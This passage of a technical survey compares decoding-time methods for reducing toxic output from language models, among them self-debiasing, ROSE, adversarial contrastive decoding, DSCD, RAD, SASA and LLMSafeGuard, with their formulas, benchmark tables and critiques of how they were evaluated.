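The method fails on some prompts, at least at its weakest setting. One prompt ended partway through an angry quotation from a police report. GPT-2 XL continued it with a death threat repeated over and over, and self-debiasing with λ = 10 produced exactly the same text. If the plain prompt already makes a threat almost certain, adding the description can hardly raise its probability, so there is little difference to penalise.

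### What the model has to know already

Self-debiasing can work only if the steered model has learned what the description means. Schick and colleagues tested this by asking models whether a text contained, for example, a threat, and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They used texts that Perspective API had scored as most and least likely to show each of six kinds of harm. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any of the six. GPT-2 XL was right 72.7 percent of the time, and T5, with 11 billion parameters, was right 87.3 percent of the time.

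These figures by model size cover only recognition, because Schick and colleagues measured the reduction in toxicity only on GPT-2 XL. In *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022), Park and Rudzicz later ran self-debiasing on the smallest GPT-2. The share of toxic texts fell from 38.9 to 31.7 percent, a relative reduction of 19 percent, compared with 52 percent for GPT-2 XL at λ = 100. The decoding settings may have differed, but we would expect such a gap if a small model barely responds to the description.

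The wording of the descriptions also matters. Schick and colleagues found that keywords such as "rude" and "racist" at λ = 100 gave slightly worse results than full descriptions at λ = 50. They also tested the method on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. It reduced the overall preference for stereotypes in all three models, but increased it for sexual orientation. In some of those pairs both sentences are discriminatory (one says that you can't trust gay men, the other that you can't trust straight men), so a description of discrimination doesn't distinguish between them.

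### A trained toxic model in place of the toxic prompt

Park and Rudzicz keep the formula and change only where the toxic predictions come from. They took a random third of OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data, and scored every document with Perspective API. They then trained a second copy of the small GPT-2 for three epochs on the most toxic documents, trying both the top 5 percent (981 megabytes) and the top 2 percent (376 megabytes). This copy's predictions replace those of the model prompted with the toxic description, and λ is 100. They tested both versions on the challenging prompts.

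| Source of the toxic predictions | Toxic | Insulting | Threatening | Sexually explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 38.9% | 31.9% | 16.8% | 23.9% |
| Description in the prompt | 31.7% | 24.0% | 15.0% | 17.3% |
| Model trained on the most toxic 5% | 29.5% | 23.2% | 14.8% | 19.3% |
| Model trained on the most toxic 2% | 32.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% | 20.0% |

Training added little. The better toxic model beats the prompt by 2.2 percentage points on toxicity, a difference of about 27 prompts that could be due to chance, and it does worse on sexually explicit text. The model trained on the smaller corpus does no better than the prompt on toxicity. Training also requires the operator to score and store nearly a gigabyte of text and keep an extra model in memory. Even this comparison favours training, because the small GPT-2 makes poor use of a description. Park and Rudzicz don't report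 perplexity, so the effect on quality is unknown.

Further pretraining on clean text reduced toxicity much more. After training on the least toxic 5 percent of documents, GPT-2 produced toxic text for only 11.2 percent of the prompts, and adding a toxic model through the formula lowered this to 5.75 percent. But further pretraining changes the weights of the steered model. Perspective API also both selected the training documents and scored the results, which is the circularity that Hartmann and colleagues object to.

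### Hand-written prompts for chat models

Chat models respond to instructions much more readily than GPT-2 does, so an operator can describe good behaviour as well as bad. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, run the model with two different system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's question. One asks for a safe and honest assistant. The other, the reverse prompt, describes a dishonest assistant that must answer everything regardless of morals or law. Their method, ROSE (Reverse Prompt Contrastive Decoding), subtracts logits instead of probabilities:

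z_new = z_safe − α · z_reverse

Zhong and colleagues set α to 0.5 for written answers. Unlike self-debiasing, this formula can raise a token's probability as well as lower it. It also flattens the distribution. If the two prompts give identical logits, α = 0.5 halves every difference between the tokens' logits, as doubling the temperature would. The flattening has no effect in their experiments, which always take the most probable token, but an operator who samples tokens would have to correct for it.

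ROSE increased the share of harmless answers given by Alpaca-13B, an instruction-following model, from 71.5 to 85.0 percent on DangerousQA and from 60.3 to 74.3 percent on HarmfulQA. ChatGPT judged the answers to both sets of harmful questions. Alpaca-7B's general ability didn't suffer. Its MMLU score went from 47.7 to 47.9 percent, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, rose from 37.3 to 43.2 percent. However, Zhong and colleagues report XSTest results only for the 200 unsafe questions, not for the 250 safe ones that would reveal over-refusal.

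A reverse prompt can give some of the benefit even when it doesn't describe harm. Zhong and colleagues also tried a nonsense reverse prompt about a pineapple-scented juggler. Alpaca-7B averaged 61.8 percent on three multiple-choice safety scores with ordinary decoding, 62.6 percent with the nonsense prompt and 63.6 percent with the proper reverse prompt. The nonsense prompt therefore produced about two fifths of the proper prompt's improvement.

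On CValues, a set of multiple-choice questions about responsible behaviour, Alpaca-7B with ROSE scored 72.5 percent, the same as a comparable safety-trained model. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained with human feedback, scored 75.8 percent by itself and 79.6 percent with ROSE. These results are weak evidence that ROSE can replace safety training, because picking the better of two answers is easier than writing a safe one.

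In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested ROSE and seven other methods on four chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found that methods that work on the output, such as ROSE, bring only modest gains in safety but usually do little damage to general ability. They also note that contrasting two sets of predictions takes a lot of computation because it requires several decoding passes.

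### Training the two prompts

*Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula as ROSE but trains both prompts. These are soft prompts, as in DetoxiGen.

ChatGPT wrote 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions. A chat model without safety training answered each one under a safe prompt, a harmful prompt and no prompt, which gave 600 pairs of instructions and answers, and ChatGPT labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Training starts from hand-written prompts. It adjusts the safe prompt to make the model more likely to refuse unsafe instructions and less likely to comply with them, and does the reverse for the harmful prompt. For both prompts, the training objective also rewards normal answers to the safe instructions, to prevent over-refusal. Training takes less than three minutes per model on one GPU. Generation requires the same amount of computation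 as ROSE, since both methods process two inputs.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of five sets, including AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and HarmfulQA. ChatGPT classified 71.4 percent of the answers as harmless with a safe prompt alone, 84.4 percent with a hand-written opposite prompt as the contrast, and 92.4 percent with the trained prompts. Nearly all of the 8-percentage-point gain from training came from models with little safety training. Bloom-7B improved from 56.2 to 75.6 percent, while Vicuna-13B stayed at 97.2 percent. As with ROSE, the hand-written opposite prompt was not essential, since using no system prompt as the contrast gave 85.4 percent.

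Zhao and colleagues also swapped the prompts one at a time on two models without safety training. Averaged over AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and HarmfulQA, the shares of harmless answers are:

| Safe side | Harmful side | Llama-2 (7B) | Llama-3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Hand-written | 82% | 86% |
| Hand-written | Trained | 84% | 90% |
| Trained | Hand-written | 88% | 98% |
| Trained | Trained | 95% | 99% |
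| No prompt | Trained | 17% | 17% |

Training the safe prompt helps more than training the harmful one, although Llama-2 needs both for the best result. The method in the last row is the closest to self-debiasing, because it contrasts the model's ordinary predictions with those under a harmful prompt. It fails badly on these models. One likely reason is that a refusal needs a whole sentence the model would not otherwise write, and making harmful tokens less likely doesn't produce that sentence. Self-debiasing had an easier task with GPT-2, which only had to continue the text less offensively.

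The effect on ordinary tasks was small. On 100 AlpacaEval instructions, Guanaco-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 92 to 85 percent, while the rates of two other models hardly changed. The trained prompts also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Under a role-play jailbreak, the share of harmless answers from Mistral-7B rose from 21 to 75 percent.

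### Contrasting layers instead of prompts

All the methods so far in this section need a second set of predictions from a full pass. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, avoid most of this cost by using the model's own intermediate layers. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often about 30, and one can convert the activations after any layer into next-token probabilities. DSCD (Detoxification with Self-Constrained Decoding) picks out three of these layers:

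- The "toxic" layer is the one where the activations for a safe and an unsafe answer differ most.
- The "safety" layer is the one whose predictions differ most from those of the toxic layer.
- The "hallucination" layer is the one whose predictions differ most from the final output.

The method adds the toxic and hallucination layers' probabilities, subtracts the safety layer's, and penalises tokens that score highly on the result. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. The method has two modes. The slower one finds the toxic layer for each input, which requires a safe and an unsafe answer. The faster one uses a layer fixed in advance for each model, such as the 28th for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The method requires no training, but the choice of layer still depends on examples of safe and unsafe text.

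In the faster mode, running time rose by 5 percent for Mistral-7B and 16 percent for Qwen2-7B, far less than a second full pass would add. The improvement in safety is harder to judge because its size depends on how the answers are scored. Dong and colleagues tested DSCD on SafeEdit, a set of harmful questions wrapped in jailbreaks, and scored the answers with a classifier built for it. By this measure, the slower mode raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average share of safe answers from 57.5 to 65.9 percent. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, the share rose only from 42.9 to 45.7 percent. The smaller gain is more believable, since Dong and colleagues write that the classifier reacts to particular tokens rather than to meaning. They also say DSCD preserves fluency, but this model's fluency score fell from 7.33 to 6.87. An existing method that edits the model's weights reached 95.2 percent safe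 answers by the classifier's count, with a fluency of 5.85.

Hand-written prompts remain in use even though the second pass adds computation. *PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) combines a ROSE-style contrast with a filter that, as in DSCD, removes implausible tokens. On SafeEdit's jailbreaks, the share of safe answers rose from 40.6 to 96.7 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 17.6 to 76.0 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 9.9 to 38.7 percent for Mistral-7B. Fluency rose slightly for Llama-2 and fell from 8.01 to 6.44 for Qwen2.5. These scores come from the same classifier that Dong and colleagues distrust. Bi and colleagues don't report safety results for the positive prompt alone, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model to be safe.

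## Reward-augmented decoding and SASA: a reward model against a linear classifier

Self-debiasing and ROSE compare two sets of predictions, but reward-augmented decoding (RAD) and Self-disciplined Autoregressive Sampling (SASA) need only one. They score each candidate token by how harmless the text would be with that token appended, multiply the score by a constant β, and add the result to the token's logit. RAD gets its scores from a separately trained reward model, while SASA gets them from a linear classifier applied to the steered model's own activations. The two methods are otherwise nearly the same, so comparing them helps to show what a separate reward model adds.

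### Where the formula comes from

Let π(i) be the steered model's probability for token i and s(i) the token's score. We want new probabilities p that give a high expected score but stay close to π. One way to express this compromise is to maximise

Σ p(i) · s(i) − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ π)

KL(p ‖ π), the KL divergence, is Σ p(i) · log[p(i) / π(i)]. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Multiplying the whole expression by β and merging the two sums gives

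Σ p(i) · log[π(i) · exp(β · s(i)) / p(i)]

Now let q(i) = π(i) · exp(β · s(i)) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the q(i) add up to 1. The expression becomes log Z − KL(p ‖ q). Since Z doesn't depend on p, the maximum is where the divergence is zero, which means that p = q. Logits are log-probabilities plus a constant that the softmax function cancels, so the answer in terms of the logits z is

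p = softmax(z + β · s)

This is the same compromise as in GenARM, applied to one token at a time, except that a larger β here means stronger steering, not weaker. If β is 50 and one token's score is 0.1 higher than another's, steering multiplies the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's by exp(5), or about 148.

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, prove this result for SASA. In their comparison table, they list SASA's guarantee of optimality as known and RAD's as unknown, although they note that RAD uses the same formula. The proof holds for any score, so it covers RAD as well. The guarantee covers only the choice of the next token, with the score taken as given. A token that looks harmless now may still lead to a toxic sentence, so the quality of the method depends on how well the score predicts whether the rest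 of the text will be toxic.

### RAD: a reward model that reads unfinished text

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, built their reward model from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. They replaced its output layer with one that produces a single number and fine-tuned it for five epochs on 2 million online comments, which human annotators had given toxicity labels between 0 and 1. For a comment of l tokens with the label y, the training loss is

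L = Σ_t t · (r_t − y)² / (1 + 2 + … + l)

where r_t is the model's prediction after reading the first t tokens. In a four-token comment, the four predictions have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The prediction for the full comment counts most, but the model also learns to guess the final label from the first few words.

Many comments share an opening, and *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) shows that the squared error then pushes the prediction towards the average of their labels. RAD's score for a fragment therefore estimates the average toxicity of full comments that begin with it. However, people wrote those comments, and the steered model might continue the same opening quite differently.

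During generation, RAD takes the steered model's k most probable tokens (20 or 50 in the experiments), appends each one to the text, and scores the results. Rereading the whole text for every candidate would be very slow, so Deng and Raffel use a unidirectional reward model, in which each token's activations don't depend on later tokens. Appending a token leaves the earlier activations unchanged, so RAD stores them and processes only the new token. For a text of 20 tokens with 20 candidates at each step, the reward model processes 400 tokens in total instead of 4,200. Storing the activations takes extra memory, which grows with k.

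The reward model stays the same size whichever model it steers, so it adds proportionally less computation as the steered model grows. Deng and Raffel estimate that, with k = 20, RAD multiplies the number of arithmetic operations per token by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large but by only 1.03 for LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters. Their figures imply a factor of about 1.26 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. These are calculated operation counts, not measured times, and they can be far off. For example, the same table lists a factor of 4 for PPLM, assuming one adjustment per token, but PPLM makes three to ten.

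Deng and Raffel tested RAD on the 10,000 harmless prompts from the DExperts experiments. With k = 20 and β = 100, average maximum toxicity for GPT-2 Large fell from 0.384 to 0.148, and the toxic rate fell from 25.7 to 0.5 percent. Perplexity rose from 11.3 to 13.7. Deng and Raffel also rescored the old DExperts outputs with the 2023 version of Perspective API and got a toxicity of 0.201.

RAD's advantage in fluency is harder to judge. Deng and Raffel take the perplexities of DExperts and GeDi from the 2021 DExperts paper, but their figure for unsteered GPT-2 Large is less than half the one in that paper. The older texts were probably sampled more loosely, which makes DExperts and GeDi look much more damaging to fluency than they were. At β = 10, raising k alone from 20 to 50 candidates increases RAD's perplexity from 12.5 to 16.9.

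RAD can steer other properties with a reward model trained for them. Deng and Raffel trained one on product and film reviews and used it to make GPT-2 Large continue negative prompts in a positive tone. RAD succeeded 42 percent of the time with k = 50 and β = 20, compared with 36 percent for DExperts.

The toxicity reward model also works on larger steered models without retraining, but less well. At β = 100, it lowered average maximum toxicity by 31 percent on LLaMA 65B (from 0.337 to 0.232), compared with 61 percent on GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel suggest that the weaker effect comes from the mismatch between LLaMA's vocabulary and GPT-2's, because the reward model receives fragments unlike its training data and gives distorted scores. Stronger steering of LLaMA 65B lowered toxicity to 0.133 but raised perplexity from 10.4 to 28.6. Deng and Raffel recommend building the reward model from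 a small model in the same family as the steered model, which means training a new reward model for each family.

### SASA: two averages and a covariance matrix

SASA's score comes from the steered model itself. Ko and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, ran the same 2 million comments through the steered model. For each comment they kept the embedding g, meaning the final activations at the last token, from which the model computes its logits. They then calculated the average embedding μ₁ of the 1,401,758 non-toxic comments, the average μ₂ of the 597,754 toxic ones, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how embeddings vary within the two groups. The classifier follows directly:

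w = Σ⁻¹ · (μ₁ − μ₂) / 2

b = (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2

margin = w · (g − b) / ‖w‖

The margin is positive on the non-toxic side of the boundary and negative on the toxic side. If the two groups are equally common and their embeddings follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other classifier makes fewer errors.

The covariance matrix matters because embeddings also vary for reasons unrelated to toxicity, such as topic. Suppose embeddings have only two independent coordinates, and half the difference between the averages is 1 in both. If the variance within each group is 1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second, w is (1, 0.1). The classifier relies mostly on the first coordinate, where the difference between the averages is larger relative to the variation within each group.

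SASA applies the softmax function to the margins of all the candidates before adding them to the logits, so the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Ko and colleagues give the example of a prompt in which someone insults another person and then writes "I wish you". The unsteered model gave "die" a probability of 0.03, among about 20 other candidates. "Die" had the most negative margin, and SASA lowered its probability to 0.003. Since no score can be negative, SASA doesn't lower the logit of "die", and its probability falls because other candidates' logits rise more.

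The change can be much larger. In another of Ko and colleagues' examples, the five candidates were "and", "which", "even", "as" and "so". The probability of "even" rose from 0.04 to 0.99, while that of "and" fell from 0.58 to zero.

The position of SASA's boundary between toxic and non-toxic text has no effect on the output, because moving it changes every candidate token's margin by the same amount and the softmax function cancels the change. MIT's news article about the research, *Training LLMs to self-detoxify their language* (2025), is therefore not quite right in saying that SASA encourages tokens on the non-toxic side and penalises those on the toxic side. SASA favours the candidate with the highest margin even if all of them are harmless, so it can alter text that needed no correction. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a later method that keeps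 the model's own choice as long as a probe rates it safe enough.

### How much training SASA avoids

SASA needs no gradient training, since the averages and the covariance matrix give the classifier in closed form. The classifier is also much smaller than RAD's reward model. For GPT-2 Large, w contains 1,280 numbers, while the reward model has 124 million parameters. But computing the averages requires comments that people have labelled. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first presented SASA without mentioning the labels in its abstract. The abstract of the final version adds that SASA learns "from labeled data".

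The labels are also rather broad. Ko and colleagues count a comment as toxic if its score is above zero. The DExperts anti-expert was trained on only the roughly 160,000 comments in the same collection that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. About three quarters of SASA's toxic examples are therefore comments that most annotators did not mark as toxic.

Fitting SASA's classifier can take more computation than training RAD's reward model. By Deng and Raffel's approximations, training GPT-2 Small for five epochs takes about 2.5 billion operations per token of comment text. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 13 billion operations to process the same token once, so fitting SASA to such a model takes roughly five times as much computation as training RAD's reward model. Ko and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy levels off at around 500,000 comments, and using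 only that many would make the two amounts of computation roughly equal. SASA also needs a new classifier for each steered model.

Users can change the steering strength without refitting the classifier. *SASA*, IBM's guide to its software for the method, describes the fitting as resource-heavy and requiring a GPU. The guide's example uses only 100 comments with the smallest GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 coordinates. A hundred comments are enough to demonstrate the software but far too few to estimate how the coordinates vary together.

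### Comparing the trade-offs

Ko and colleagues ran both methods on Llama-2-7b without chat training and drew 25 continuations for each prompt. The results for the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts are:

| β | RAD, average maximum toxicity | RAD, perplexity | SASA, average maximum toxicity | SASA, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.870 | 5.28 | 0.870 | 5.28 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 5.33 | 0.829 | 5.72 |
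| 50 | 0.757 | 5.59 | 0.624 | 6.75 |
| 100 | 0.684 | 5.92 | 0.528 | 7.03 |
| 300 | 0.550 | 6.86 | 0.442 | 7.17 |
| 500 | 0.481 | 7.33 | 0.426 | 7.20 |

At β = 500, SASA is better on both measures. But comparing the methods at the same β can be misleading, because their scores are on different scales and the same β can steer one more strongly than the other. On GPT-2 Large with harmless prompts, for example, RAD has lower perplexity at every β, while SASA has lower toxicity at every β except 10. The next table therefore compares their fluency at similar levels of toxicity, using pairs of settings from Ko and colleagues' results.

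| Steered model and prompts | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, harmless | 0.184, perplexity 7.54 | 0.191, perplexity 10.16 |
| GPT-2 Large, challenging | 0.438, perplexity 9.32 | 0.433, perplexity 13.64 |
| Llama-2-7b, harmless | 0.143, perplexity 6.41 | 0.146, perplexity 7.34 |
| Llama-2-7b, challenging | 0.550, perplexity 6.86 | 0.528, perplexity 7.03 |

RAD is clearly more fluent on GPT-2 Large and somewhat more fluent on Llama-2-7b with harmless prompts. On the challenging prompts for Llama-2-7b, SASA is better only below a toxicity of about 0.53, where the two curves cross. SASA can reach lower toxicity than RAD in all four settings, at least for β up to 500. The MIT article describes SASA as performing on par with RAD, which is fair for Llama-2 but overstates SASA's performance on GPT-2.

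SASA does best on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model that Meta trained to follow instructions. On the challenging prompts, it cut average maximum toxicity from 0.727 to 0.234 and the toxic rate from 89 to 17 percent. At a perplexity of 7.4, toxicity was 0.283 with SASA and 0.408 with RAD. Ko and colleagues conclude that an aligned model's embeddings carry more information about toxicity. That may be true, but Llama-3.1 differs from Llama-2 in much more than alignment, and they didn't test the version of Llama-3.1 without instruction training.

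SASA seems to improve relative to RAD as the steered model gets better, which makes sense because a better model produces better embeddings. However, Ko and colleagues mention no reward model for RAD other than its original GPT-2 Small one. If they used it with the Llama models, part of SASA's advantage there would come from the vocabulary mismatch that Deng and Raffel described. Using a reward model from the Llama family for RAD would make the comparison fairer.

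Less varied output could also explain some of SASA's low toxicity figures. If strong steering makes the 25 continuations nearly identical, the worst is hardly more toxic than the typical one, so average maximum toxicity falls even though typical toxicity hasn't changed. SASA's results barely change between β = 300 and β = 500, as we would expect if the decoder were already choosing the highest-scoring token almost every time. Deng and Raffel report that RAD's output becomes moderately less varied under strong steering, but Ko and colleagues don't report variety for either method.

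A low temperature also weakens the effect of the added score, and Saglam and Kalogerias found SASA ineffective at 0.1.

### Other prompts and other kinds of harm

Ko and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7b on AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. At β = 500, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.468 to 0.264 with RAD and to 0.142 with SASA. SASA also had lower perplexity (6.3, against 10.5 for RAD). This is SASA's clearest advantage over RAD, but it is weak evidence about dangerous content, which Perspective API can miss if the wording is polite.

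On the first 1,000 prompts from BOLD, which are openings of encyclopedia articles about people and other subjects, toxicity fell from 0.214 to 0.050 with RAD and to 0.023 with SASA. Both methods reduced the toxic rate from 3 percent to zero, so the difference between them has little practical meaning. In a separate test on BOLD's articles about actors, the unsteered model had a toxic rate of 6.6 percent for women and 3.1 percent for men. SASA reduced both rates to zero, and RAD reduced them to 0.3 percent for women and zero for men.

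The difference between the methods depends on the kind of harm. On the challenging prompts, Llama-2-7b's score for threats fell from 0.308 to 0.099 with RAD and to 0.024 with SASA. Its score for profanity fell almost equally with both, from 0.929 to 0.392 with RAD and to 0.380 with SASA. Swearing probably remains common because many of these prompts break off just before a swear word or in the middle of one. Like DExperts, SASA can't help if the only plausible next token completes the swear word.

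A word filter can do something in these cases, but at a high price. Ko and colleagues combined SASA with a list of 403 banned words:

| Method on Llama-2-7b, challenging prompts | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASA, β = 10 | 0.829 | 94.2% | 5.72 |
| SASA, β = 10, with word filter | 0.517 | 49.5% | 14.15 |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.426 | 44.7% | 7.20 |
| SASA, β = 500, with word filter | 0.178 | 8.0% | 19.66 |

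The filter more than doubles perplexity at either steering strength. With weak steering it isn't worth using, since strong steering without a filter gives lower toxicity and much lower perplexity. Some of the increase is unavoidable. If a prompt stops halfway through a swear word, the reference model will assign a low probability to any other ending, and a human reader might find it odd too.

### What the labels add over self-debiasing

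Like SASA, self-debiasing relies on the steered model's own knowledge of toxicity, but it uses a written description instead of labelled comments. Ko and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 Large with the challenging prompts. Self-debiasing with λ = 10 reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.380 at a perplexity of 14.3, and SASA reached 0.267 at 15.4. Self-debiasing matched SASA's toxicity only at λ = 100, where its perplexity was 23.5. On this model, then, the labels allow much more fluent text at the same toxicity.

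The exact figures should be read with some caution. Self-debiasing at λ = 10 reduced the toxic rate from 97.6 to 39.4 percent here, whereas Schick and colleagues found that the same setting reduced the share of toxic texts by only a quarter. The decoding procedures probably differed. SASA and RAD may also benefit from the circularity that Hartmann and colleagues object to, since both were trained on Jigsaw's labeled comments, while self-debiasing used no such labels.

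### Running time

Ko and colleagues measured the time and memory that each method needed for the same generation task:

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.1 hours, 3.1 GB | 2.9 hours, 15.5 GB |
| RAD | 5.5 hours, 4.3 GB | 5.6 hours, 16.7 GB |
| SASA | 2.9 hours, 3.8 GB | 3.1 hours, 17.3 GB |

On Llama-2-7b, SASA took 7 percent longer than unsteered decoding and RAD took 93 percent longer. But Ko and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the methods without optimisations such as RAD's reuse of earlier computation. Deng and Raffel's estimates suggest that RAD should add only about a quarter to the computation for a model of this size, so an optimised implementation would narrow the gap considerably.

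SASA's speed may also depend on the test conditions. The linear classifier takes almost no time to run, but it needs the steered model's embedding of the text with each candidate appended. With ten candidates, a 7-billion-parameter model has to process ten tokens per step instead of one. A GPU generating a single text often has enough spare capacity to do this almost as quickly, but a busy server has less, so the extra work might slow it down. SASA's extra work also grows with the size of the steered model, whereas RAD's stays the same. Copying the stored activations for each candidate may also explain why SASA used more memory than RAD on Llama-2-7b, even though RAD loads a second model.

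SASA should need very little extra computation to control several properties at once. The embeddings are the same for all of them, so each additional property needs only another small classifier. Ko and colleagues leave this for future work.

### A reward model that scores every token at once

Troshin and colleagues reduce the computation RAD needs by removing the separate pass for each candidate. They treat RAD's scores as a table with a row for every possible text so far and a column for every possible next token. If a token's toxicity never depended on context, all the rows would be the same, giving the table a rank of 1, and the reward model would be no better than a list of words with fixed penalties. The more a token's effect depends on its context, the higher the rank can be, up to the size of the vocabulary.

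RAD's design allows for a very high rank, but Troshin and colleagues found that the rank of its actual scores tended to stay below the number of coordinates in the reward model's activations, which is under 800. A much simpler calculation can produce such a table. Their version reads the text once, obtains its activations h, and scores every token v as

s(v) = h · w + h · W e(v)

where e(v) is the token's embedding, and the vector w and matrix W are trained. The first term rates the text so far, and the second estimates how much the token would change that rating. The first term is the same for all tokens, so it has no effect on which one the decoder chooses, but including it in training slightly improved fluency.

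Troshin and colleagues trained this model to imitate RAD's original reward model. They plotted toxicity against fluency at different values of β, and the two methods' curves nearly coincided on GPT-2 Large. The curves also nearly coincided on Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, where they used a reward model built from TinyLlama, a small model with the same vocabulary. Training directly on the labelled comments also worked but gave slightly less fluent text at low toxicity. An open toxicity classifier ranked the methods in the same order as Perspective API.

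Much of the computation in RAD's reward model is therefore unnecessary for ordinary toxicity. With one pass per token instead of 20, the total computation for GPT-2 Large would be less than 1.2 times that of the unsteered model, down from 3.4 times, by Deng and Raffel's way of counting. Troshin and colleagues warn that other rules may need the full model. Their example is a list of which people a system may or may not mention. No first name or surname is forbidden by itself, so the score for a surname depends entirely on the first name before it. With enough names on the list, the simpler model can't represent the rule exactly.

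## LLMSafeGuard: rejecting text that resembles harmful examples

RAD and SASA use labelled comments to build a model or classifier that scores every candidate token. LLMSafeGuard stores the toxic comments themselves and discards any partial text that is too similar to one of them. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Real-time Safeguarding the Text Generation of Large Language Model*, present it as a replacement for trained control models. (This is a different group from the one that developed DSCD.)

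### Three complaints about trained control models

Dong and colleagues' first complaint is that each new rule requires a new control model, which takes data and time to train. Sometimes the control model also depends on the steered model. One example is CriticControl, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation*, trained on GPT-2's own writing. GPT-2 continues thousands of prompts, a toxicity classifier scores the finished texts, and a small network called the critic learns to predict the final score from an unfinished text. During generation, CriticControl multiplies the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens by

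V(text + token) / V(text)

where V is the critic's estimate of the probability that the finished text will be clean. If V is 0.8 for the text so far and a token would lower it to 0.2, the token's probability falls to a quarter before rescaling. RAD's reward model learned how people finish a comment, whereas the critic learns how the steered model does, so a different steered model may need a new critic.

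A critic can sometimes enforce a new rule without being retrained. Kim and colleagues trained a single critic to keep GPT-2 Medium on any of seven topics. It succeeded 89 percent of the time on those topics and 73 percent of the time on topics it hadn't been trained on, such as food and games. They didn't test whether this also works for new kinds of harm.

The second complaint is that intervening at every token pushes the model away from the words it would have chosen, which makes the text less fluent. The third is that it slows generation. In Dong and colleagues' test, GeDi took 0.98 seconds to write 50 tokens, eight times as long as GPT-2 Medium alone. But Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022) measured 0.96 seconds for GeDi and 0.51 for the same unsteered model in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, so GeDi took less than twice as long. The GeDi times are nearly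 the same, and the ratios differ because the unsteered model ran much faster in Dong and colleagues' test. They may have used it to generate many texts at once, which reduces the average time per text.

### Filtering a beam search

Beam search ranks partial texts by the sum of their tokens' log-probabilities. LLMSafeGuard keeps 40 candidates at a time in the toxicity test and filters them as follows:

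1. Sentence-BERT, a trained encoder, converts each candidate into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. The filter computes the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector of every stored harmful example.
3. It rejects a candidate if the similarity to any one example is 0.3 or more.
4. Beam search supplies the next most probable candidates until 40 have passed.
5. If all the candidates fail, decoding goes back to the previous checked step.

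The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts they represent have little in common.

The filter doesn't change the probabilities of the candidates that pass, so the output is still the most probable text the filter allows. Unlike DExperts, LLMSafeGuard can keep moving down the list of candidates when every plausible token is bad. One test prompt ended just after a man shouted an obscenity. GPT-2 Medium repeated the obscenity five times, and the continuations from GeDi and CriticControl also contained it. With LLMSafeGuard, the man said "so-and-so" instead, and the text then described his arrest.

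### Spacing out the checks

Comparing every candidate with every example takes time. When Dong and colleagues checked at every step, the share of rejected candidates fell from 42 percent at the first step to 5 percent after 25 steps. They concluded that later text needs fewer checks and set the interval with this rule:

next check = current step + ⌈2^(λ · (0.3 − similarity))⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and λ is 200. If the similarity is 0.30, the next check comes one step later. At 0.29 it comes after 4 steps, at 0.28 after 16, and at 0.27 after 64. A drop of 0.03 in similarity can therefore end the checks on a 50-token text.

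The printed formula uses the lowest similarity between any candidate and any example. With thousands of examples, at least one pair would almost always be unrelated, and the checks would stop after the first step. But the experiments had about 19 checks per text, so the software must calculate something else. It may measure each candidate's similarity to its closest example and use the lowest of those values. If so, the safest candidate would determine how soon the filter checks the riskiest one again.

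Dong and colleagues compared the rule with simpler schedules:

| Schedule | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.106 | 8.12 | 0.72 |
| Every fifth step | 0.132 | 7.79 | 0.52 |
| Steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | 0.163 | 7.98 | 0.51 |
| Similarity rule | 0.124 | 7.85 | 0.51 |

The rule takes 29 percent less time than checking at every step, but it is only slightly better than checking every fifth step. These results also weaken the second complaint, because checking at every step hardly raises perplexity. Fluency therefore seems to depend more on how a method intervenes than on how often.

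Rejections may also fall because the filter becomes less sensitive as the text grows. The encoder represents a whole text with one vector, and a single insult probably changes the vector of a long text less than that of a short one.

### Results on GPT-2 Medium

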